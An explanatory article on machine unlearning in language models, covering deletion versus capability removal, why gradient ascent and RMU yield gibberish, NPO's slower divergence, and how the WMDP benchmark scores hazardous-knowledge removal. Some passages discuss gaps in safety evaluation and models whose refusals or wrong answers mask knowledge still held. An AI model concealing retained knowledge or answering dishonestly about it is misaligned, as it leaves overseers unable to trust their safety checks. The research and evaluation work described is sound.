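# Whether incoherent output on forgotten content counts as unlearning success

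## What can unlearning promise, and what might a model say afterwards?

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows the effect of certain training data, or no longer has certain knowledge. A person may ask a company to erase their personal data, a publisher may object to the use of its books, or a laboratory may want to release a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon. As a side effect, some unlearning methods cause large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to answer questions about the forgotten material with blank lines, one word repeated over and over, or a random list of words. Researchers disagree about whether such incoherent output means that unlearning has worked, partly because "unlearning" can refer to two different promises.

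### Training, loss and the cost of starting again

In next-token prediction, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow a given text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more likely.

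Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss on a whole answer is the average over its tokens. Gradient ascent, the most common baseline for unlearning, raises the loss on chosen texts.

Those chosen texts are the forget set. The retain set is the data on which the model should behave as it did before. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built both sets from invented material. They had GPT-4 make up 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of it. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest.

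The surest way to remove the influence of a forget set is to discard the model and train a new one without those texts. Many papers call this retrained reference the "gold standard". Retraining a large commercial model is very expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on the final training runs of its released models at about $500 million. A developer could save up deletion requests and handle many in one run, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that thousands of people might make requests, so the developer could still have to retrain many times. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) mentions both the cost and a second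 obstacle for outside auditors, who cannot see the proprietary training data and so could not build the reference even if they had the money.

Small tests avoid the problem. TOFU's invented authors enter the model only in a short final round of training, so Maini and colleagues could get their reference model by repeating just that round. Two graphics cards were enough for all their experiments.

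### Deletion and capability removal

Unlearning was originally meant to delete data from trained models. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still debated. Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* that early researchers looked for ways to get the same result as retraining with less computation. One approach split the training data into separate portions, so that a deletion request meant retraining only the part of the system that had used the data.

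Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, give the definition in its current form. Training involves chance: two runs on the same data end with different parameters. The comparison therefore has to be between the range of models that unlearning might produce and the range that retraining might produce. Write Θ′ for the unlearned model, Θ_R for a model trained only on the retain set, and 𝓛 for the probability distribution of each. Unlearning then succeeds when

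$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where Dist is some measure of the distance between two distributions and τ is a tolerance fixed in advance. With τ at zero the distributions are identical, and this is exact unlearning. Any larger tolerance gives approximate unlearning. Researchers may measure the distance between parameters or between behaviours, and Yoon and colleagues accept several measures as long as the baseline remains retraining without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add a warning about the exact version: agreement on a finite list of prompts does not establish it.

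It is doubtful that gradient ascent could ever keep this promise. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study unlearning methods that use only the forget set. They trained Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The models diverged within a few steps, and the resulting change in accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% between orders. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the gap between two models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so both cannot end up close to the same retrained reference. A defender of the definition might reply that each training order has its own reference, in which case divergence alone does not show failure. The result also does not cover methods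 that use retain data during unlearning, as many practical ones do.

A developer may instead promise to remove a capability, such as explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous. No list of training texts defines this target. The knowledge may come from records that nobody can identify, as Xu and colleagues observe, and a model may also piece it together from harmless material. Since the developer can't tell which data to leave out when retraining, success has to mean that the model no longer shows the capability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting similarly, requiring that the updated system no longer exhibit or retain the knowledge or behaviours that a set of examples demonstrates, and that its performance on unrelated tasks stay the same.

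An unlearning method can remove data without controlling what the model outputs, or the reverse. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrains an image model from scratch. The new model may still draw something very like Spiderman, because it generalises from the remaining data. Conversely, a model that never outputs a fact may still hold it in its parameters. Data protection law may require actual removal, while Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may only require controlling the output.

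### The argument over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deletion. They do not object to the other goal, but they argue that it depends on a policy choice which the shared name hides. If a model must forget bomb-making, someone has to decide whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry, because no dataset settles the question. The same is true of whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital. Yoon and colleagues would call such work suppression, editing or alignment, depending on its aim.

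They also argue that the loose usage has distorted how unlearning is measured. Many papers claim to remove the influence of data, but then report how rarely the model repeats the old answers. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove its influence. The model would score well if it declined to answer the questions in that dataset, even if it kept all the general mathematical skill it had gained from them.

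Still, the wider usage is well established. WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and RWKU, which tests the removal of real-world knowledge, are both presented as tests of unlearning. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists unlearning as a way to remove hazardous capabilities, while noting its origin in privacy and copyright. Yoon and colleagues address the objection that not answering is enough in many deployments, and they grant this where exposure is the only risk. They also call it a reasonable compromise to keep the broad word and add qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided each qualifier comes with its own baseline.

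Gradient ascent shows why the baseline matters more than the label. Ren and colleagues class it as a removal method because its designers meant to reverse training. Yoon and colleagues class it as output suppression because it lowers the probability of certain texts without guaranteeing that the model will resemble a retrained one. The two classifications are compatible because the first is based on what the designers intended and the second on what the method guarantees.

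### Five replies to one question

The two promises lead to two standards for judging a model's output. Under the retraining standard, unlearning succeeds if no one can tell the model apart from the retrained reference. Under the suppression standard, it succeeds if the unwanted content is gone, whatever appears in its place. Qiu and colleagues show how easily research shifts from the first standard to the second. Because the retrained reference is usually unavailable, they restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else.

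A third view, the coherence standard, also requires replies about the forgotten material to be readable and sensible. *MEOW* (2024) takes this position, arguing that blank, canned or nonsensical answers would greatly harm users' experience of a general-purpose model.

Suppose a model learned about an invented novelist, Oda Ferrant, whose mother kept a lighthouse, and a developer then tried to make the model forget Ferrant. A user asks what Ferrant's mother did for a living. The table gives five possible replies and the standards each could meet.

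| Reply | Retraining | Suppression | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer: "Oda Ferrant's mother was a lighthouse keeper." | Only if the retain set also supplies the fact | No | Readable, but nothing is forgotten |
| Paraphrase: "She looked after a lighthouse." | Only if the retain set also supplies the fact | No, though a score that matches exact words may miss it | Readable, but nothing is forgotten |
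| Fluent wrong answer: "Oda Ferrant's mother was a schoolteacher." | Yes, if the reference would guess in the same way | Yes | Readable; whether it is sensible is in dispute |
| Refusal: "I don't know the answer to that." | Only if the reference would also decline | Yes | Yes |
| Gibberish: "lamp lamp lamp lamp lamp" | No | Yes | No |

The retraining column needs some care, because that standard concerns the whole range of a model's behaviour, and a single reply is only evidence for or against meeting it. A model that was never trained on text about Ferrant has still learned English and been trained on text about many other novelists and their parents. It will probably guess, or say it doesn't know if its other training taught it to, but the absence of one author would not make it repeat "lamp". Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may invent a plausible answer for lack of evidence,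 and regard this as an expected result of deletion.

Scores that count words in common with the old answer can rank these replies in the wrong order. The schoolteacher reply shares five of the seven words in the true answer, only because both follow the form of the question, while the gibberish shares none. Where a lower score means better forgetting, gibberish scores better than the kind of guess a retrained model would make. Yoon and colleagues make the same point about refusals, which can push such a score towards zero while moving the model away from its reference.

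Supporters of coherent output disagree about whether an unlearned model should give wrong answers. *MEOW* aims for incorrect but understandable replies. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that the model should be honest about what it no longer knows, and treats dishonest replies as a safety risk. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also counts a made-up answer as a failure and asks for "honest ignorance". It adds that a refusal may hide knowledge that is still intact, so a refusal is weak evidence of removal.

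### Local incoherence and general collapse

A model that answers the Ferrant question with a string of repeated words may be showing either local incoherence or general collapse. In local incoherence, the model produces gibberish on prompts about the forgotten material but answers other questions normally. In general collapse, it produces gibberish on ordinary prompts too.

*BLADE* (2026) shows an example of local incoherence. The method sometimes produces non-linguistic output on forget-set questions, while its sample answers to retain-set questions stay coherent. The paper defends this as "a feature of targeted forgetting", because a plausible wrong answer could mislead someone and obvious nonsense would not. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows examples of general collapse. After gradient ascent, the model repeats the word "always" when asked about forgotten authors, retained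 authors, real authors and facts about the world. The paper concludes that gradient ascent achieved its "success" only by breaking the model.

No one seriously argues that general collapse counts as successful unlearning. A collapsed model would meet the suppression standard, read literally, because it leaks nothing, but the definitions of Barez and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues both require the model to keep its other abilities. The dispute is about local incoherence. A reply to a forget-set question cannot show whether the incoherence is local or general, so evaluators also have to ask about other topics.

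Unlearning can damage answers about content the model was meant to keep. When Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent together with ordinary training on retained examples to remove 5% of their invented authors from a Llama-2 model, answers about the remaining invented authors deteriorated sharply, those about real authors deteriorated less, and those about world facts hardly changed. In other runs, they saw gibberish on all three of these subjects and on the forgotten authors after only two passes through the forget set, even with methods that used retained data. One reply about a forgotten author began in good English, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind", and then repeated the word "running".

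## Why do unlearning methods produce gibberish instead of ignorance?

Unlearning methods can produce gibberish because the usual training objectives do not specify how an ignorant model would answer. Gradient ascent makes the old text less likely without specifying what should replace it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method aimed at hazardous knowledge, scrambles the model's internal representations of the forbidden text.

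### One token under gradient ascent

Before it writes a token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Call the token that comes next in the training text *t*. The loss on it is $-\log p_t$. The slope of this loss is $-(1-p_t)$ with respect to the target's own score and $p_i$ with respect to the score of any other token. Ordinary training moves the scores against these slopes to reduce the loss, while gradient ascent moves them along the slopes to raise it. With step size η, one update is

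$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta\,(1-p_t), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq t)$$

The target's score falls by η times (1 − *p*), and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already has. The rises add up to the size of the fall because the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − *p*. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) derive the same expression for these changes in score in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*.

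Suppose the forget set contains the sentence "Oda Ferrant's mother looked after a lighthouse", and only four tokens could follow "a". The model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.7, "beacon" 0.2, and "school" and "farm" 0.05 each. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers the score of "lighthouse" by 0.3 and raises the scores of "beacon" by 0.2 and "school" and "farm" by 0.05 each. The table shows further updates. Real training uses much smaller steps and changes the scores only indirectly, through the model's parameters.

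| Updates so far | "lighthouse" | "beacon" | "school" and "farm", each | Loss on "lighthouse" | Next fall in its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.281 | 0.061 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.443 | 0.414 | 0.071 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.606 | 0.074 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.801 | 0.058 | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.920 | 0.031 | 4.06 | 0.98 |
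| 6 | 0.003 | 0.970 | 0.014 | 5.91 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00005 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 9.84 | 1.00 |

The loss has no upper limit, since $-\log p_t$ grows without bound as $p_t$ approaches zero. By the last rows, each update adds almost 2 to the loss, half because "lighthouse" falls and half because "beacon" rises. *LUME* (2025), a set of unlearning tests, warns that this unbounded objective can lead to nonsensical output for all inputs.

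Gradient ascent also pushes the target's score down harder as the model forgets. The push is weakest at the start, when the model still gives the old answer, and approaches its maximum as the answer disappears. If training simply minimised the target's probability $p_t$, the push would be $p_t(1-p_t)$, which shrinks to zero as $p_t$ does. But gradient ascent minimises the logarithm of $p_t$, which divides the push by $p_t$ and leaves $1-p_t$. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) identifies this division as the main reason gradient ascent forgets too much.

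Almost all of the lost probability goes to "beacon". The scores of "school" and "farm" rise at every update, but their probabilities start to fall after the third because the score of "beacon" rises faster. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training examples change a network's predictions, calls this the squeezing effect. In the thesis's simplified model, the most likely remaining token always gains probability, and the other tokens tend to lose probability if that token is far enough ahead of them.

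Cha and colleagues interpret the same formula differently. They criticize gradient ascent for "gradient spread", meaning that it wastes effort on raising the scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens. The two descriptions apply to different starting points. If no alternative stands out in a large vocabulary, the increases are spread thinly. Even then, more likely tokens get larger increases, so a small lead tends to grow.

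In this example, the word that ends up most probable is "beacon", a near-synonym of the forgotten word. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that a model can drop a word and express the same idea with another. Their derivation assumes that the remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, which would give "beacon" 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The exact update gives it more than 0.99, so the simplification understates the problem. At this stage the output is fluent and still reveals what Ferrant's mother did, although a score that counts matching words may record a success.

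### From a synonym to a repeated word

If a single prediction were unlearned in isolation, the model would end up producing a paraphrase. It produces gibberish only when many predictions share the same parameters. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) points out that an update aimed at one token can also change other scores through these shared parameters.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* shows how such side effects add up in a model where training changes only the final layer. The network represents each context, meaning the text so far, as a list of numbers *h*. Each token has its own list of weights, and its score is the dot product of the two lists. One gradient-ascent update on context *h* changes the score of a non-target token *i* in another context *h′* by

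$$\eta\, p_i\,(h \cdot h')$$

The more alike the two contexts are, the more of the rise carries over. A token that is moderately likely in many similar contexts gets a rise from each of them, while the forgotten words differ from sentence to sentence, so each falls separately. The thesis calls this "negative gradients unite".

A small experiment in the thesis used a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicted each token from the one before. Training it only to make random sequences more likely flattened its probabilities. When training also made another sequence less likely for each of these, the probability in every context concentrated on the same one or few tokens. Pure gradient ascent is even less constrained, because it only makes sequences less likely and has no positive examples to counteract that.

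Gradient ascent will also lower the probability of a near-synonym such as "beacon" if another sentence in the forget set says that Ferrant's mother "lit the beacon every night". "School" and "farm" are then tied as the most likely answers, and any small advantage one gains will grow. The token that ends up most likely has no particular connection to the question, because it got there by being common across contexts or by an accident of training. Once one token is the most likely almost everywhere, it is also the most likely after itself, so the model keeps repeating it.

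Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded such a decline in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. They made a model unlearn a document about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent and a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of retained documents. They then asked the model when and where Newton, Aristotle and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton were born. The retained documents covered Aristotle but not Hinton.

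| Passes through the data | Newton (to be forgotten) | Aristotle (in the retained documents) | Hinton (in neither set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full original answer | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Says it cannot know the birth details of historical figures | Correct | Says it does not know |
| 10 | "Sorry", then "Christmas" repeated | Correct year, then "Christmas" repeated | "I apologize", then "Christmas" repeated |

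Midway through unlearning, the model seems to have forgotten Newton, but it has also forgotten Hinton, who wasn't a target. A few passes later, all three answers become gibberish. The penalty protected the answer about Aristotle for longer because it applied to text about him.

Before unlearning, the model answered that Newton "was born on Christmas Day in 1642", which may explain why it later repeats "Christmas". If the forgotten document gave the date in another form, such as 25 December, "Christmas" was a likely alternative, and gradient ascent would have raised its probability. That fits the squeezing effect, though the sample answers alone cannot confirm it. In those answers, the word also spreads to unrelated contexts, such as a sentence about a Greek philosopher.

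*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* compared the direction of each unlearning update with the direction that would improve the model's performance on other data. Gradient ascent did the most damage in the early layers, which the paper associates with general knowledge. This would help explain why a method aimed at one topic can cause general collapse.

### Why reversing training does not restore ignorance

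*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that gradient ascent on the forget set does not reverse the original training. Gradient ascent is meant to undo training on a text by raising the loss that training lowered, but the original training took its steps from different parameter values, with other texts mixed in. Reversing it would require knowing what parameters the model would have reached without the forget set, and the current model's gradient does not contain that information.

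A retrained reference has a finite loss on the forgotten text. Suppose its training data never mentioned Ferrant, and it gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.02, as one of many things a person might look after. Its loss is then 3.9. In the worked example, the model's loss passes this value between the fourth and fifth updates, and the objective includes nothing to stop it from rising further. Even when the two losses match, the model's other probabilities are wrong, because it puts about nine-tenths of its probability on "beacon", while a model ignorant of Ferrant would spread its probability over children, shops, farms and much else.

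Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, saw the overshoot in experiments on TOFU, which measures forget quality by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained reference. When the task was to forget two authors, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not change this. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

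*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step of gradient ascent can remove a training example from linear models and simple two-layer networks. A memorised example has an unusually low loss, and one well-chosen step can bring the loss back up. The proof does not cover repeating the step until the text is as unlikely as possible.

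Longer unlearning runs can leave a model further from the retrained reference than it was before unlearning. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) reports that this could happen in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, when the forget and retain sets were statistically related. The method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Some such relation is hard to avoid in a language model, because even two sets of English biographies share grammar, vocabulary and common facts.

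A designer might replace the open-ended objective with a fixed target, such as equal probabilities for all tokens. Ji and colleagues object that this erases general linguistic information along with the targeted facts. A model with no information about Ferrant would still predict a noun after "looked after a". The correct target is whatever the retrained reference would predict, but Ji and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem because measuring those predictions requires the model that unlearning is supposed to produce.

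### NPO slows the divergence

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to weaken the push on text that has already become unlikely. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, keeping only the rejected half. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the current model gives to a whole forget-set answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the probability that the original model gave it before unlearning. (The "ref" here is not the retrained reference.) NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update for that answer by the weight

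$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\,\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\,\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta}}$$

where β is a setting that controls how quickly the weight drops. At the start the two probabilities are equal and *W* is 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent.

For a 20-token answer with β set to 0.1, if unlearning makes every token half as likely as before, the whole answer becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, times less likely. The ratio of its new probability to its old one, raised to the power 0.1, is 0.25, so the weight *W* is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. If every token becomes ten times less likely, the answer becomes 10²⁰ times less likely, the same power gives 0.01, and *W* is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. NPO's gradient on that answer is then about a fiftieth of gradient ascent's. With β close to zero, *W* would stay near 1 throughout, and NPO would reduce to gradient ascent.

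Zhang and colleagues prove that this slows divergence in a logistic regression model, assuming that the forgotten examples have little in common. The distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from update 100 to update 1,000 under NPO therefore moves the model roughly as far as going from 10 to 100 did.

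Logarithmic growth still has no upper limit. The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, but it reaches zero only when the model gives the forgotten answer no probability at all, whereas a retrained reference model would give any ordinary English sentence some probability. NPO therefore delays incoherence but doesn't rule it out. The delay may be long enough in practice, since forget quality under NPO in the TOFU experiments levelled off after several passes and held for the rest of the run.

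The results also depend on what else the training includes. Ji and colleagues tried to make a model forget 20 of TOFU's authors and measured how well it still answered other questions. The original model scored 0.62. Gradient ascent alone reduced this to 0, and NPO alone to 0.26. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised the scores to 0.17 for gradient ascent and 0.53 for NPO.

Readable answers about the forgotten authors also seem to require training on the retain set. In Zhang and colleagues' sample answers, NPO with retain-set training gives fluent but incorrect replies, in much the same form as before unlearning. When they increased the weight on the retain set from 0 to 2, forget quality improved, which surprised them. They conjecture that the retained examples preserve sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts. At a weight of 5, forget quality dropped again, perhaps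 because the retained examples outweighed the forgetting.

Zhai and colleagues used an automatic gibberish detector to score the fluency of answers about forgotten authors. On a Llama-2 model, the retrained reference scored 0.89, NPO 0.81, and gradient ascent with retain-set training 0.23. Gradient ascent alone scored 0.74, but only because it had hardly forgotten anything. It still reproduced 92% of the memorised tokens, compared with 67% for the reference. On the newer Llama-3.1, gradient ascent with retain-set training scored 0.80 and NPO 0.85. The amount of gibberish therefore depends on the model and on how long and how strongly it is trained, as well as on the objective.

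Other methods stop pushing the target token down at some point, or push probability towards another token. The objective in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* stops acting on a token once its score is a set margin below those of selected competitors. Cha and colleagues use a bounded loss that lowers the target and raises the next most likely token. Both methods address the runaway loss, but the designer or the original model still determines what replaces the target. In the Ferrant example, the next most likely token is "beacon", so the method of Cha and colleagues would begin by making "beacon" more likely, which is fluent but still leaks the forgotten content.

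### RMU steers the model towards noise

RMU works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer. During training, it pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one randomly chosen direction and holds those for other text in place. Dang and colleagues set out the objective in a paper for the AAAI 2025 conference, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024). Write $h(x)$ for the activations that the model being trained computes from text *x* at the chosen layer, and $h_0(x)$ for those of a frozen copy of the original. The forget and retain losses are

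$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathrm{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathrm{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

and RMU minimises $L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}}$. Here *u* is a random direction, fixed before training and scaled to length 1, *c* sets how large the new activations should be, and α sets the importance of leaving other text alone. Dang and colleagues used 6.5 for *c* and 1,200 for α when they applied RMU to the seventh layer of Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters.

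To explain the output, Dang and colleagues assume that unlearning has worked perfectly, so that every token of a hazardous text produces the same activations, *cu*, apart from a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the user asked, so they have no information about the question from which to assemble an answer. Dang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the score of the next token follows a normal distribution whose spread depends on how sensitive the later layers are to the small error. They argue that this randomness amounts to low confidence, and that low confidence produces wrong or nonsensical replies.

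The second half of the argument is less secure than the first, because a random score is not necessarily a low one. To connect the two, the paper relies on earlier findings that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers. It tests this by giving the original and unlearned models 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, generating 30 tokens for each, and recording the highest score at every token. The unlearned model's highest scores clustered around lower values. This supports the paper's account, but the highest score is an imperfect measure of confidence, because adding the same amount to every candidate token's score would raise it without changing any probability.

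The effect of *c* fits the analysis. Larger values lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions faster, but also significantly lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. With *c* fixed at 6.5, RMU worked when applied to layers 3 to 10 but largely failed in later layers, where activations are already longer than 6.5 and training did not move them to the target. Dang and colleagues therefore propose setting *c* in proportion to the length of the original activations.

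Gradient ascent acts on the predicted words and tends to make the model very sure of a wrong one, while RMU removes the information the model would use to predict and seems to leave it unsure of any word. Just as important, RMU's training has an end point, because its forget loss is lowest when the activations reach *cu*. Its retain loss meanwhile holds other activations near their original values. Incoherence confined to the forgotten content is therefore a more natural result of RMU than of gradient ascent, which has no end point and tends to damage other outputs too.

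RMU's target is still not ignorance. A model that had never read about a particular virus would treat a question about it like any other question about an unfamiliar virus, and would guess from general biology or admit that it did not know. RMU instead pushes the model's activations for the question toward a random vector, unlike those that ordinary text produces. It can therefore produce gibberish even when training goes as planned, whereas gibberish from gradient ascent is largely a sign that training went too far.

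## Why do hazardous-knowledge tests accept gibberish?

The standard test of hazardous-knowledge removal does not assess what a model writes about a hazardous topic. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, along with RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Gibberish on those topics therefore did not count against RMU in its designers' own evaluation. There are also reasons to accept gibberish, though they are stronger for some uses of a model than for others.

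### How WMDP scores a model

WMDP consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them for more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public list of questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions test a proxy (the "P" in WMDP), which is knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as facts an attacker would have to learn first.

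The proxy seems to work reasonably well in biology. Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so RMU's effect extended to more dangerous material than the public questions contain.

To score a model, an evaluator gives it a question, four answer options and the word "Answer:". The evaluator then checks which of the tokens A, B, C and D the model scores highest as the next token, and counts that as the model's choice. Random guessing gets 25% right on average.

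Suppose that an unlearned model gives the token "more" a probability of 60% at this point, A 0.4%, and B, C and D 0.1% each. If the model wrote freely, it would probably begin with "more" and might keep repeating it. The test records A as the answer, which earns the mark if it is correct and makes the model look ignorant if it is wrong. The gibberish doesn't affect the score either way, because the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters.

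Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct multiple-choice answer suggests a model has a piece of knowledge, but doesn't show that the model would explain it helpfully to a user. They suggest that tests with open-ended conversations may suit future models better.

Two other tests check for side effects. MMLU has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, according to *ICCU* (2026), and Li and colleagues score it by letter, as they do WMDP. MT-Bench is the only one of their three main tests that involves written replies. It consists of ordinary requests in multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades the replies for fluency and helpfulness.

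A model that is incoherent only on forgotten content can do well on all of these tests. MT-Bench grades its writing on everyday topics, where it writes normally, and WMDP records only its multiple-choice answers on hazardous ones, so no score reflects the wording of an answer about a pathogen or a software exploit. MT-Bench does detect general collapse. Two of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with RMU, one of which uses gradient ascent, reduced Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.00 and 1.43.

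### RMU's scores

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models. The table gives each score before and after unlearning. All are percentages except those for MT-Bench.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

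They did not try to remove the chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

Li and colleagues describe the Zephyr and Yi results as near random. A model guessing blindly on the 1,273 biology questions would usually score within about two and a half points of 25%, so Zephyr's 31.2% is more than luck. Some hazardous knowledge may remain, or some of the wrong options may be easy to rule out without it.

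The second explanation raises a problem with using 25% as the target. A person who knows ordinary biology but nothing about weapons could probably eliminate some options and score above chance. One would expect a score of exactly 25% from a model that cannot use the question at all. RMU is designed to produce that condition, which is different from ignorance of weapons.

RMU's predecessor, CUT, had a target closer to ignorance. It was introduced in the first release of the WMDP paper and steered activations on hazardous text in a "novice-like" direction. Li and colleagues later found that random directions worked just as well because the benefit came from making the activations larger, so they simplified CUT into RMU. But the two methods were equivalent on WMDP, MMLU and MT-Bench, which don't test written answers about the removed topic. These tests could not have shown whether one method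 made the model answer like a novice and the other made it babble.

Later papers have mostly kept these tests. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy as better-preserved usefulness. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) claims to control hazardous capabilities because WMDP cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. A check for gibberish would not be hard to add. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) gives a language model a written definition of gibberish and uses it to judge each reply. This judge passes a clear answer even if it is wrong, and fails a correct answer surrounded by nonsense.

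### The argument from harm

Developers remove hazardous knowledge from a model to keep people from using it to hurt others. An attacker needs instructions to follow, and a page of repeated words contains none. For that purpose, it makes little difference whether the model refuses, outputs gibberish or prints blank lines.

*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), a set of dangerous requests for checking chatbots, follows this reasoning and labels replies by whether they would help someone do harm. It classes garbled and confused replies as "suboptimal" but not unsafe. It even excuses a model that went along with a request for bomb-making instructions, because the reply was only that one could mix a few chemicals together.

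A second reason to accept gibberish is that these tests have no retrained model for comparison. *ICCU* points out that WMDP's hazardous knowledge, unlike TOFU's invented authors, overlaps with what models learn in their initial training, so researchers unlearn from an off-the-shelf model. For biology, Li and colleagues used a forget set of research papers, including those used to write the test questions. A model retrained without those papers would still encounter many of the same facts in other papers and in textbooks.

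Li and colleagues also distinguish their goal from unlearning for privacy or copyright. They withhold the WMDP questions from the unlearning method because they want it to generalise from a sample of text to a whole field of knowledge. Critics who object that a retrained model would not produce gibberish therefore have no such model to cite. They may still be right, since a model without weapons knowledge would hardly answer a question about influenza by repeating "more". But without a retrained model for comparison, evaluators cannot measure how much the unlearned model differs from one.

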